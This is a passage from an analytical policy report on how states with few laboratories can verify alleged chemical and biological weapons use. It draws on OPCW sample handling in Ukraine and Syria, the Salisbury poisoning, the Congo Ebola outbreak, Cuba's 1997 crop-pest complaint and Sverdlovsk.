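Accounting for the chlorine would be especially useful because it does not depend on traces in soil. Officials could compare the number of cylinders that entered the country with the number that reached waterworks and factories. If some were missing, inspectors would know which deliveries to trace and could use serial numbers to match missing cylinders to any found at attack sites. A shortfall would not prove that the army took the cylinders, since the war has destroyed water plants and probably their records too.

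To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an outsider thinks a government is equally likely to be willing to investigate but unable to, or unwilling. Suppose a willing government would formally ask the OPCW for help 80% of the time and an unwilling one 10% of the time. If the government asks, the probability that it is willing rises to 89%. If it has had ample time and has not asked, the probability falls to 18%. A general appeal for training is much less informative. If willing governments make one 90% of the time and unwilling governments 70%, an appeal raises the probability only to 56%.

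The timing and terms of an invitation also affect how strongly it suggests innocence. Inviting outsiders to visit any site within days of an attack is risky for a guilty government. The risk is lower two years later, because the army has had time to clear the sites, and lower still if the government chooses which sites the visitors see. Sudan's offer to admit American experts deserves some credit, since they would have come from the accusing government. An offer to let OPCW inspectors choose the sites would be stronger evidence.

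SUNA cites Sudanese analysts who see the accusations partly as a way to force access to sensitive military sites. The CWC partly addresses that worry by letting an inspected state cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much access inspectors get. A government that proposed such limits would look more cooperative than one that refused entry.

A government willing to investigate may still be guilty, since its officials may be divided. Health officials might want to know what happened at Al-Jaili while officers who know the answer keep it from them. Outsiders should therefore ask whether the army has opened its own records, such as flight logs for 5 and 13 September 2024, as well as whether the foreign ministry is cooperating.

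The United States can be judged in the same way. It can give its analysis to the OPCW's Secretariat in confidence, and the committee's claims could then be tested against it. The director-general complained in November that she had received no detailed information, which implies that Washington had not done so.

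## Can outside laboratories make up for what the host state lacks?

Foreign laboratories can analyse samples for a state that has no laboratory of its own, and they usually do it well. But they can't analyse samples that nobody collected, and they will seldom notice that someone spoiled a sample before sealing it. How much they help therefore depends on when outsiders take charge of the evidence. In a full OPCW investigation, outsiders take charge at the site, but in Ukraine since 2024 they have done so only after Ukrainian officials had collected and sealed the samples.

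### From a trench to two laboratories

The OPCW described how the Illinka samples were handled. The grenade landed at 16:38 on 20 September 2024. A soldier who went to look about ten minutes later smelled something pungent, and his eyes watered for about five minutes. The unit's commander then told everyone to stay away from the grenade. Investigators from Ukraine's security service arrived on 22 September, about 43 hours after it fell, and filmed themselves as they worked. They took the grenade, soil from a dark splatter beside it and, as a control, soil from the trench wall about ten metres away.

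When the OPCW team came to Ukraine, it checked that the Ukrainian seals were intact, sealed each package inside another one and shipped them to the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands. The next day it interviewed four people who had witnessed the attack, passed on the reports or collected the samples. Only the team, the witness and an interpreter were in the room.

Staff at the OPCW Laboratory opened the packages in front of Ukrainian diplomats. They mixed each soil sample until it was uniform and divided it into equal portions. They extracted the grenade's contents with two solvents and divided the liquid in the same way. The director-general chose two designated laboratories, which each received a set of portions and worked separately. Both had to look for banned chemicals, their precursors and breakdown products, explosives and tear gases, and to report anything they could confidently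 identify, even below one part per million.

The OPCW Laboratory normally adds a blank and a control containing a known chemical to the samples it sends to designated laboratories, as in the proficiency tests. If a laboratory finds something in the blank or misses the chemical in the control, the OPCW knows not to trust its other results.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two designated laboratories must analyse any inspection sample that needs off-site analysis. They must return unused material to the Technical Secretariat, which has to account for the samples. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate. If it disputes the result, it can send its portion to a laboratory it trusts, at home or abroad. However, a second analysis does little to resolve the dispute unless the portion came from the same mixed material and both sides sealed it.

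The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* requires the final report of a full investigation to describe where and when the OPCW's team took its samples. In a technical assistance visit like the one to Ukraine, the team has to reconstruct the place and time of sampling from the host state's records.

### What splitting protects against

Splitting a sample between laboratories protects against one laboratory's mistakes, such as dirty glassware or a misread spectrum. It also makes a result harder to falsify, because another laboratory has the same material.

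But an error made before a sample is sealed affects the results of every laboratory that tests it. If one false allegation in 20 involves a contaminated sample, as in the earlier example, requiring two laboratories to agree lowers the share of false allegations wrongly supported only from about 6% to just over 5%. Requiring even ten laboratories to agree could not bring it below 5%.

Mixing the material first also makes disagreements easier to interpret. If two laboratories receive different handfuls of soil, one handful may contain a droplet that the other lacks, so their results can differ and both be correct. If they receive portions of the same well-mixed soil, a difference in results more likely comes from the laboratories.

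After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission called UNSCOM worked to dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors recovered fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed. Iraq admitted making the nerve agent VX but denied ever putting it in a weapon. In June 1998, a US Army laboratory reported breakdown products of VX on some of the fragments.

Iraq rejected the result, and UNSCOM had further samples analysed in France, Switzerland and the United States. These tests did not confirm VX, but the French laboratory reported a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent or from another source. Experts met in October but did not resolve the matter, and UNSCOM asked Iraq for an explanation. The inspectors left in December, shortly before American and British air strikes.

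Iraq had no trusted laboratory of its own, but the laboratories involved were among the best in the world. The difficulty was that traces on corroded metal are uneven, and wiping a surface removes some of what the next analyst would need. A negative result from a later swab therefore does not refute an earlier positive one, although the positive one might still have been a mistake. The OPCW has since used a better method for such objects. When it received a burned drone from Ukraine in 2025, its laboratory wiped the frame once with solvent and split the liquid between two laboratories.

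### When only one laboratory finds a trace

The drone case shows how to read such disagreements. On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone and shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. It crashed and burned, with two grenades beside it. Ukrainian investigators collected seven samples the next day. The OPCW team later took custody of the samples and interviewed six people. The table shows the laboratories' results, from the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025).

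| Sample | Both laboratories reported | Only one laboratory reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade 1 | CS and related chemicals | One more breakdown product |
| Plants near grenade 1 | CS and related chemicals | One more breakdown product |
| Grenade 2, burned | Breakdown products of CS | CS at very low levels |
| Soil near grenade 2 | The explosives TNT and RDX | CS and a related chemical at low levels |
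| Control plants, about 15 metres away | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |
| Control soil, about 15 metres away | Nothing relevant | CS at very low levels |
| Wipe from the drone's frame | Nothing relevant | CS at very low levels |

In four of the seven samples, only one laboratory found CS itself. This can happen without either laboratory being careless. If a sample contains so little CS that each laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting it, both will find it a quarter of the time, neither will find it a quarter of the time, and exactly one will find it half the time, which makes a split result the most likely outcome.

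A false alarm is less likely than a faint trace. If each laboratory wrongly reports CS in 2% of clean samples, exactly one of them will do so about 4% of the time. Someone who thought a faint trace and a clean sample equally likely before the results should put the probability of a real trace at about 93%. The 2% is an assumption, but the OPCW's tests of its designated laboratories suggest that it is not too low.

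It is harder to explain how CS reached the control soil. The gas could have drifted there, or the people collecting the samples could have carried it on their gloves. It could also have remained from an earlier attack, since the OPCW had already found CS on a grenade and blackened plants from the same observation post. One laboratory also found a very low level of CS in the control soil from Illinka. A witness there said that the people packing the samples had felt their faces burn, though sweat might have caused this.

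None of this casts much doubt on the finding that the grenades contained CS, because both laboratories found CS or its breakdown products in every grenade. But it makes the soil weaker evidence of an attack on that particular day. Two or three more control samples from farther away would have helped, and collecting them would have required only containers and a few minutes, if conditions at the front line allowed it.

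A reader could easily miss these differences. In the covering note to the Mariivka report, the OPCW attributed the detection of traces in the control soil and on the drone to analyses by two laboratories, without mentioning that only one had found them. The Russian state agency TASS wrongly reported that the experts had found CS in all the samples, although neither laboratory had found any in the control plants. A government weighing such a report needs someone who will read the results for each sample.

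Photographs of the burned grenade also show what looks like part of a fuse close to it, but the Ukrainian team did not collect the object. The OPCW could reconstruct the fuse from parts found with the other grenade, so the omission did little damage. If there had been only one grenade, no laboratory could have made up for the missing object.

### What the visits to Ukraine established

By June 2025 the OPCW had published three reports on its technical assistance visits about CS in Ukraine. The second, in February 2025, covered nine samples from beside Ukrainian dugouts. The OPCW (2025) found CS, related chemicals or breakdown products in all the grenades among them, and CS or its breakdown products in the soil and vegetation where the grenades had lain.

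In October 2024 Ukraine (2024) thanked the OPCW for equipment and for several courses that taught Ukrainian experts to take samples for investigations of chemical weapons use. Such training may be the most valuable outside help a host state can get, because it improves sample collection, and foreign laboratories cannot correct mistakes made at that stage. The Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) described the same training and equipment as help "in preparing falsification".

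Ukraine also gave the OPCW more than 100 documents about the seven Mariivka samples, including custody forms, interview records, video transcripts, and hash values, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. The OPCW compared these with one another, with the times stored in the photographs, and with messages on the witnesses' phones. These checks are good evidence against careless handling, and they make fabrication harder because a forger would have to make all the records agree. But they can't exclude a deception organised by a whole security service.

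The OPCW did not say who had used the tear gas. Its first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical, according to an OPCW statement quoted in The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024). In its reports, the OPCW calls the forces across the front line "opposing troops". Ukraine attributed the Illinka attack to Russia in November 2026, with support from the OPCW's experts. The parties had decided in June 2018 that the director-general may lend technical expertise to a state trying to identify the perpetrators of an attack on its territory.

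Russia has mostly disputed evidence that did not come from outside laboratories. TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev’s report on chemical incidents if warranted* reports that Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, said the 79-page Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a Telegram channel that no longer exists and on copies of documents "whose origin cannot be verified". He offered no evidence of fabrication. But even if two laboratories agree that a grenade contained CS, that does not authenticate a video or a delivery note, so the case against a particular Russian unit is less secure than the chemical finding.

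The visits also cover very few incidents. Quell reported that Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 since 2022, with troops needing medical care in 3,000 of them. Ukraine chose which cases to submit, presumably those with the best evidence, so the three reports can't show how many of the other allegations are true. Ukraine asked the OPCW to publish each report on the day Ukraine received it. If the requesting state decides whether a report becomes public, a disappointing result might never be published, so headquarters should ask how many visits ended without a published report.

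Russia, which alleges that Ukrainian forces have used the choking agent chloropicrin, has also asked for technical assistance. Tarabrin said in July 2026 that consultations on a visit by OPCW experts were continuing, according to TASS's *Russia waits for OPCW to react to Kiev’s use of toxic chemicals*. If the visit happens, the OPCW may well receive samples that Russian forces collected, and Russia's objection to the Ukrainian samples would then apply to its own.

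*The Straits Times* reported in "Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use" that 34 countries and the European Union wanted the OPCW's own mechanisms to identify the perpetrators. That would make attribution more neutral, but investigators would still start with samples that Ukraine had collected.

### When impurities identify the maker

In Syria, laboratories went further and connected a chemical to its maker. OPCW investigators did not reach Khan Sheikhoun after the sarin attack of April 2017, so they interviewed survivors and witnesses elsewhere and relied largely on environmental samples that others had taken. Both the Syrian government and its opponents supplied material, and laboratories found sarin or its traces.

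Analysts found hexamine, the additive that Syria had declared, and PF6, a phosphorus-fluorine compound that forms as a by-product in some methods of making sarin. According to Spiez Laboratory, PF6 linked the samples to Syria's production method. Other marker chemicals matched samples from Syria's stockpile. The quality of the sarin suggested that it was made in something like a chemical plant. Samples from attacks on the town of Ltamenah had a similar profile.

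This comparison was possible because Syria had joined the CWC in 2013 and given up its chemicals for destruction, which left investigators with samples of the stockpile. Without those samples, foreign laboratories could have identified the sarin but would have had nothing to match its impurities against. Such samples may not exist for a state with a secret programme.

Detailed chemistry can also partly compensate for an uncertain chain of custody. Anyone who wanted to plant evidence at Khan Sheikhoun would have needed sarin with the same impurities as the Syrian government's. They could have stolen it or deliberately copied it, but that would have been much harder than adding any available sarin to a bag of soil. The same argument does not apply to chlorine or CS from an ordinary commercial source.

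Two other Syrian cases had more modest results. In one, shells hit the village of Um-Housh, north of Aleppo, in September 2016. Syria reported the attack to the OPCW, and Russian military specialists gave the OPCW's team a mortar round they had already handled. In 2017 the OPCW concluded that two women from the village had been exposed to mustard gas. It could rely on the women's accounts, medical evidence and blood results as well as the round. A joint UN and OPCW team later held Islamic State responsible.

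Russia's involvement was a reason for caution because it was fighting on the Syrian government's side, just as Ukraine's role is a reason for caution over the CS samples. In both cases the sensible response was to look for evidence that the interested state had not handled alone. Such evidence is easier to find for mustard gas than for many other agents, because mustard gas causes characteristic blisters and leaves chemical traces in the blood for weeks.

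Syria said that armed groups had fired chlorine at government-held districts of Aleppo on 24 November 2018 and that about 100 people had needed treatment. The OPCW sent a team, interviewed people and had samples analysed, but reported in October 2020 that it could not establish whether anyone had used chemicals as a weapon. Access was easier than at Khan Sheikhoun because the Syrian government controlled the area and wanted an investigation. Good laboratories were also available, but the samples and testimony were not enough to reach a conclusion. Neither Syria nor the opposition could fairly claim that the report had settled the matter.

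### Why Britain asked for confirmation

Britain needed no outside help to identify the poison used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. Within days, scientists at Porton Down, Britain's designated laboratory a few miles from the city, identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain nevertheless asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit.

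Britain asked the OPCW to check its findings on the 2018 Salisbury poisoning because it was the victim, the investigator and the accuser. Russia denied involvement and suggested that Britain might have made the poison itself. However good Britain's laboratory at Porton Down was, other governments would have had to trust Britain to trust its result. The OPCW team took blood from the three patients and collected samples around Salisbury. It also received portions of the British samples so that its laboratories could check Porton Down's work. In April the OPCW confirmed the British identification of the agent and noted that it was very pure.

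Independent sampling made this confirmation stronger than the one in Ukraine, because nobody had to rely on British custody of the samples alone. Such sampling was possible because the site was in a peaceful city and the host government could guarantee access. A state with few laboratories but a secure site could invite the OPCW in the same way, and would gain even more than Britain did.

Neither laboratory result identified the attacker. Porton Down's chief executive said his scientists had not established where the agent was made, and the British government based its accusation partly on intelligence. On 4 April, the Executive Council rejected Russia's proposal for a joint investigation with Britain by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. The OPCW did not confirm the poison's identity until eight days later, and the many abstentions suggest that Britain's own account had not persuaded every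 government to take a side.

Russia then used the OPCW's quality controls to attack the finding. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found BZ, the incapacitating drug that investigators had looked for in Mozambique. The OPCW explained that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample, unrelated to Salisbury. The control had worked as intended, but a partial account of the results made it look like evidence against the finding. The OPCW could reduce the risk of such confusion by telling all parties in advance that every shipment contains controls, and by disclosing their contents after the laboratories report.

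### Contracts, transport and cost

A designated laboratory cannot always start work when a crisis begins, because it must sign a technical arrangement with UNODA before it can accept samples from a UNSGM mission. Spiez Laboratory expects to have only a few days to do so. The arrangement covers transport, escorts, secrecy, the handling of waste and the return of leftover material, and some of its terms need approval from ministries rather than scientists. Swiss and American experts have drafted a template so that governments can settle these questions beforehand.

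Participants at a 2025 workshop on the template also discussed whether the UNSGM needs a hub laboratory to prepare and split samples. The OPCW has its own laboratory for this. Without a hub, the UNSGM mission would have to make sure that separate laboratories received comparable portions, or it could face the kind of dispute UNSCOM had over the warheads.

The visitors also need legal protection. Ukraine and the OPCW's Secretariat concluded an agreement on privileges and immunities for technical assistance visits in August 2023, and Ukraine's parliament ratified it in April 2024, according to the law that the Russian Ministry of Defence reproduced in its slides. A state that waits for an attack before negotiating such an agreement may lose weeks. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this delay for its inspectors by requiring parties to give them long-term entry visas within 30 days of acknowledging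 the list of names.

Sending toxic samples across borders also requires approved packaging, a carrier willing to take them and clearance in every country on the route. Near a front line, escorts and a safe road may be harder to find than a laboratory. The host state can reduce the burden by collecting small, well-chosen samples. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis* recommends looking for several kinds of material, including used respirator canisters, which have filtered the air a soldier breathed.

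A UNSGM mission depends on the resources that member states contribute. Laboratories may also have to keep their records for years because, as Spiez Laboratory notes, new methods sometimes justify analysing old samples again and courts may want the results as evidence. A UN body that prepares cases about crimes in Syria received 498 requests for assistance from 17 jurisdictions. It is building two case files on chemical attacks in 2015 and 2017, and defence lawyers may question the laboratories' analysts about every step of their work. A criminal court may also demand stronger proof than a fact-finding mission needs.

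### Whose laboratories are they?

A government that receives an unwelcome result can object that a few states, many of them in Europe, own most of the designated laboratories. The objection has some merit because analysts usually work for a government, often for its defence ministry, and that government may already have taken a side. A state without a laboratory must accept their results or pay somebody else to repeat the analysis.

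The OPCW formally replies that any party's laboratory may apply for designation. Candidates can begin with a simpler competency test, and the OPCW describes several stages between that and designation. But the right to apply is of little use to a ministry that cannot afford the instruments or keep trained chemists. The OPCW can answer this part of the objection only by helping more laboratories qualify.

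The testing procedure discourages laboratories from inventing results, because they do not know which samples in the shipment are controls and have to expect that another laboratory will contradict a false result. Russia, China and Iran also have designated laboratories, so the network is not simply Western. The portion of the samples that the host state keeps offers a further check, provided that somebody outside the dispute can analyse it.

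Using two laboratories gives less protection if both belong to close allies of the accuser. Their technical errors would still be independent, but they might face the same political pressures. For a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, the OPCW's director-general could choose one laboratory in western Europe and another in China or India. Moscow would find it much harder to dismiss a result on which both agreed. He may already choose this way, but the parties can't tell because the OPCW keeps the laboratories' names secret. He could reassure them without naming the laboratories by stating that neither belonged to a party to the dispute or to one of its military allies.

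## Why do biological investigations depend more on the host state?

Foreign laboratories can usually identify a bacterium from a good sample, but this is weaker evidence of a violation than identifying a nerve agent, because bacteria and viruses also cause natural outbreaks. Investigators therefore have to show that an outbreak differs from a natural one in the same place. Most of what they need for this comparison is in the host state: past case counts, samples from the first patients, and the strains that local laboratories have kept. They also rely on someone in the host state to notice the outbreak.

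### Noticing an attack

Victims of a nerve agent usually fall ill within minutes or hours, close to the point of release. People who inhale anthrax spores may feel well for days, sometimes weeks, and may have travelled before they fall ill. An investigation of a biological attack therefore tends to start in a clinic rather than at the release site. The first person to see the evidence is a local nurse or doctor, who may reasonably treat a fever as malaria and test for nothing else.

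For biological attacks, the earlier sensitivity calculation needs one more factor, the chance that someone recognises that the outbreak needs investigating. If local clinics recognise only half of attacks, the sensitivity of 0.24 with an excellent laboratory in that example falls to 0.12, and a better foreign laboratory cannot help with the attacks the clinics miss.

Clinics can recognise an unusual outbreak only if they know the usual pattern of disease. Ten anthrax cases in a month would be alarming in a district that normally has one a year, but a district that averages eight a month would have ten or more in over a quarter of months by chance alone. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) lists signs that can distinguish an attack from a natural outbreak, such as unusually severe illness, cases in the wrong season or region, and illness in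 unexpected age groups. A foreign epidemiologist can look for these signs within days of arriving, but only by comparing the outbreak with years of existing records.

Delay harms biological investigations differently from chemical ones. A contagious germ multiplies, so investigators can often still find it in new patients months later. But the first patients recover or die, antibiotics can clear the germ from their bodies, and their families forget where they had been. Later patients caught the disease from other people, so investigators learn little from their movements about where it started.

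The UNSGM has never investigated an alleged biological attack. The Secretary-General can open an investigation without the Security Council's approval but cannot force a state to admit the team. Jakob and colleagues want better preparation for missions that run alongside a public health or police investigation. Doctors, police and weapons inspectors might all want access to the same patients and samples, and a state with one functioning laboratory would struggle to serve all three.

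### Identify, characterise, attribute

Microbial forensics uses laboratory methods to trace a germ to its source. Analysts first identify the species. They then determine its strain and look for signs that someone altered its genes or processed it for release. Finally, they try to attribute it to a source, such as an animal population, a laboratory's stock or a weapons programme.

| Stage | Question | What the host state usually has to supply |
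|---|---|---|
| Identify | Which species is it? | An alert doctor, early samples, and either a suitable test or transport to a laboratory that has one |
| Characterise | Which strain is it, and has anyone altered or processed it? | Living germs or well-preserved DNA |
| Attribute | Where did it come from? | Strains from local patients, animals and soil for comparison, and records of the first cases |

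Identification is the easiest stage for good laboratories, as the RefBio exercises showed. Attribution is hard even for a rich state. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Scientists recognised the strain as Ames, which many laboratories used for research. The FBI collected more than 1,000 Ames samples and found four distinctive mutations from the letter spores in only eight, all connected to one flask at a US Army institute. The National Research Council reviewed the work in 2011 and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but could not by itself prove it.

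Haiti had few laboratories when cholera broke out in October 2010, and many Haitians blamed UN peacekeepers from Nepal. Scientists compared the Haitian strain with 24 samples taken from patients in Nepal that year and found that some were almost identical. Foreign laboratories could make this comparison for Haiti because Haitian samples had been kept and Nepal's public health laboratory shared its own. A government with a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to share its strains.

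### A month of negative tests in Congo

In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo had difficulty with the first stage, although its health officials suspected the right disease. Several species of virus cause Ebola, and the one spreading in the north-eastern province of Ituri was Bundibugyo, which is rare. The first documented cases date from 15 April, according to allAfrica's *Ebola*. WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026) reported that the laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested its first samples on 30 April. It used GeneXpert, the automated machine on which the country's Ebola surveillance relies. The result was negative, as were the results from further samples about two weeks later. The machine's test detected the Zaire species, the usual one in Congo, but not Bundibugyo.

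Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national biomedical research institute in Kinshasa, said the Bunia laboratory had set its negative samples aside instead of sending them to the capital, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed a Reuters report. Two samples collected on 3 and 7 May did not reach Kinshasa until 14 May. Samples arrived at 17°C instead of 4°C, and in quantities too small for full testing. The institute found the virus in eight of 13 samples using three testing systems, and officials confirmed the outbreak on 14 May.

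Repeating the GeneXpert test could not have helped, because it would have missed the same species every time. But the negative results still made another Ebola species more likely. Suppose that before testing, officials had put the probability of the Zaire species at 60%, another Ebola species at 10% and a different disease at 30%, and that their test detected 95% of Zaire cases and nothing else. After one negative result, the probability of another Ebola species should have risen to 23%. That would have justified sending a sample to Kinshasa at once, which required a cool box and transport but no new instrument in Bunia.

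Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, points out that scientists had known about the virus for nearly two decades and that tests for it existed. She blames gaps in the wider system for the failure to get those tests to patients in time.

The delay had causes other than weak testing. Congo's health minister said that people in the affected area thought the illness was mystical, and that mourners had touched the body of a health worker who died on 24 April. A former mayor of Mongbwalu, a mining town, told Reuters that 60 to 80 people had died there before the local authorities raised the alarm. Many accounts treated the health worker as the first case, but allAfrica reported that this was wrong.

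These lost weeks would have badly damaged a weapons investigation. Investigators would have wanted to know where the earliest patients had been before they fell ill, but by mid-May many of the people who could have told them were dead, and better testing later could not have recovered that information.

Early counts were also unreliable. At one point officials reported more than 1,000 suspected cases and nearly 250 suspected deaths. By early June they reported about 380 confirmed cases and 60 deaths, according to a BBC report reproduced in CBW Magazine's *Chemical and Biological News*. Laboratories had found that many patients had other illnesses, such as malaria. The confirmed figures may be too low because they leave out people who died without being tested.

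Outside help improved testing quickly. By 11 June seven laboratories and a mobile one were working in the region, using a South Korean machine that detects Bundibugyo, and a technician in Bunia reported results within 12 hours. On 2 July, seven weeks after Congo had confirmed the outbreak, WHO (2026) gave its first emergency listing to a Bundibugyo test. But the virus had already spread widely. *Provincial Index Case of Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Disease in South Kivu Province* (Kaleme, 2026) reports that seven provinces had confirmed cases by late October.

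### Cuba and the crop pest, 1996–97

Cuba eventually identified the organism in its complaint against the United States, but nobody could establish how it had arrived. On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw a crop-spraying plane, which the US State Department used against drug crops, release a greyish mist about seven times. Cuba had authorised the flight. On 18 December *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that feeds on plant juices, appeared in potato fields in Matanzas province, on the plane's route. The Militant, a socialist newspaper, reprinted Cuba's account, in which officials called the insect difficult to diagnose and "unknown to the majority of Cuban specialists". The national quarantine laboratory confirmed the species only on 14 February 1997, 58 days after the first sighting. At the end of March Cuba notified the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and asked for technical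 and financial help against the pest.

The airliner crew's testimony was Cuba's best evidence. They reported the mist immediately, two months before anyone noticed the insects, and their captain, who had flown spraying aircraft, was sure it was not smoke. This is good evidence that the plane released something, but no evidence that it released insects.

Cuba's dating of the infestation was much weaker. From the number of insects in December, its specialists estimated that the infestation had begun three or four generations earlier, around 21 October. But they gave the length of a generation as 15 to 21 days, which allows any starting date from 25 September to 3 November. That window also includes Hurricane Lili, which crossed Matanzas on 18 October. Farm workers had planted the infested potatoes around 10 November, only 38 days before the discovery, so any insects from the plane would have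 had to live on other plants for nearly three weeks. This is possible because they eat almost any crop or weed.

Cuban officials also argued that a natural infestation would have started in eastern Cuba, near Haiti and Jamaica and more than 600 kilometres from Matanzas. This would be a good argument if the insects spread mainly by flying, but Cuba's own account stated that they spread mostly when people move seedlings, fruit and soil, which could bring them in through any port or airport.

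The insect was already spreading around the Caribbean. It had reached Guadeloupe in 1985 and devastated melon and aubergine crops there, according to *Thrips palmi in Guadeloupe and Martinique* (1988), a notice from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization. An American entomologist told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that plant material and even hurricanes often carry it into new areas.

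According to VERTIC's *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), the US government replied that the pilot had used a smoke generator to make sure the airliner saw him, and that the pesticide tank had contained fuel for the long flight. In *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba*, Rodríguez Parrilla (1997) objected that published descriptions of the aircraft did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment and that the pilot had never told air traffic control of any danger. He also calculated that the plane could fly about 1,300 kilometres on its ordinary fuel tanks, whereas the flight covered 1,100. These objections made the American explanation look incomplete, but Cuba's account was still only a possibility.

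At the consultative meeting in August 1997, Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions, and the United States opposed it. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) lists other steps the two governments could have taken. Cuba could have asked for a UNSGM investigation, or challenged the United States to prove that the plane's equipment could not disperse insects. The United States could have proposed an independent genetic analysis to trace the insects' origin. This would have required insects from other Caribbean islands for comparison, and it might have shown which population Cuba's insects belonged to, but not whether they had arrived by plane or in a crate of vegetables.

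According to the United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some parties felt they had lacked time to resolve the matter, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. In December the chairman, Ian Soutar, partly attributed the lack of a definitive conclusion to the technical complexity of the subject and "the passage of time". The Miami Herald reported that eight Western governments had considered the charge false or unproven, while China and Vietnam could not draw definite conclusions.

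The insect more likely arrived accidentally or naturally, given how far it had already spread. Regular surveys of Matanzas starting before October 1996 could have made the case much clearer. If inspectors had found the insect there in September, the accusation would have failed. If they had repeatedly found none until November, natural spread would still have been possible, but Cuba could have shown that the insect had arrived recently instead of estimating the date.

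### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union had plenty of laboratories, and local pathologists recognised the disease within days. Officials announced that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, which was believable because livestock in the region did catch anthrax.

The United States suspected a leak from a military biological facility and asked the Soviet Union for an explanation in 1980. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and presented figures for 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with anthrax of the skin. Meselson, who had helped develop the bee explanation for yellow rain, was among the American scientists who found the doctors' account plausible.

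The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson and colleagues visited the city that year and again in 1993. The security service had removed the hospital records, so the team used a list of the dead and interviews with families to work out where each victim had been in early April. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Further along this line, sheep and cows had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

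Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had also kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 2016 scientists sequenced the bacterium from the preserved tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering. A foreign laboratory with only a sample would therefore have identified an ordinary Russian strain, which was consistent with the story about meat.

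The Soviet Union's capacity made its false account more convincing, because its officials could present a complete and professional set of figures. A poor state reporting honestly might have sent a file full of gaps, and a headquarters that judged the two files by their completeness would have trusted the false one.

Outsiders refuted the official account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak with information that the government no longer controlled. Most of their methods were simple, and health workers in a state without advanced laboratories could record where patients had been, note the weather and preserve tissue in formalin. In Sverdlovsk, officials suppressed this information for 13 years.

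The American government was right about Sverdlovsk in the same years that it pressed its much weaker case about yellow rain, so its record of accusations was a poor guide to whether either allegation was true.

### Would the proposed reforms help?

Soutar concluded from the Cuban case that the BWC urgently needed a verification protocol, which its parties were then negotiating. The draft would have created an organisation with inspectors who could investigate suspicious outbreaks on site. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would endanger military and commercial secrets. A standing team of inspectors would have helped states with few laboratories more than most other proposals, because it could have collected samples and analysed them abroad. But it would still have depended on local clinics to notice the outbreak and on local records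 to show what was normal.

In December 2022 the parties created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. It covers verification, transparency, scientific advances, international cooperation and preparedness, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, a US government statement. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block a result. By the end of 2024 its members had discussed but not agreed on two new bodies, one to promote cooperation and assistance and one to review scientific developments.

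The assistance body would help a weak host state more than the scientific reviewers would if it paid for sample transport, disease surveys and staff as well as instruments. The reviewers could also help, for instance by warning governments that their standard Ebola test detects only one species of the virus. Neither body would investigate an allegation or settle a dispute like Cuba's.

For the UNSGM, Jakob and colleagues recommend more training and experts from more regions, which would help a mission find people who know the local diseases and languages. They also describe initiatives to give the Security Council a larger role, which critics regard as attempts to undermine the mechanism's independence. This change could harm weak states in particular, because a small country now needs to convince only the Secretary-General, whereas any of the Council's five permanent members might be able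 to veto its request.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The system's value to a state with few laboratories would depend on what data it examined, which he did not explain in the speech.

A system that analysed genomes could help with characterisation, since some laboratories in the RefBio exercises produced a correct genome but missed what was important in it. A system that monitored health reports would depend on their quality. In Bunia it would have received a series of negative Ebola tests, and it could have helped only if designed to treat a cluster of deaths with negative tests as a reason for concern.

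Attacks are so rare that false alarms would also be a serious problem. Suppose a system reviewed 10,000 outbreaks a year, one of which was an attack, and had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It would raise about 100 false alarms a year, and each alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being correct. States with patchy records would probably have more than their share of these false alarms, because an ordinary outbreak looks unusual when nobody has recorded the earlier ones.

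An alarm could still be useful as a private prompt to send a sample to a second laboratory. Using it as a public accusation would be dangerous, particularly for a government without specialists to check the system's reasoning. Governments would also have to agree on which data to trust, and some already disagree about the basic facts. CBW Magazine noted that Russian investigators again claimed in May 2026 to have evidence of American-funded biological weapons work in Ukraine. A system that used their documents would produce different results from one that excluded them.

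## What could a state with few AI specialists check about computing power and training?

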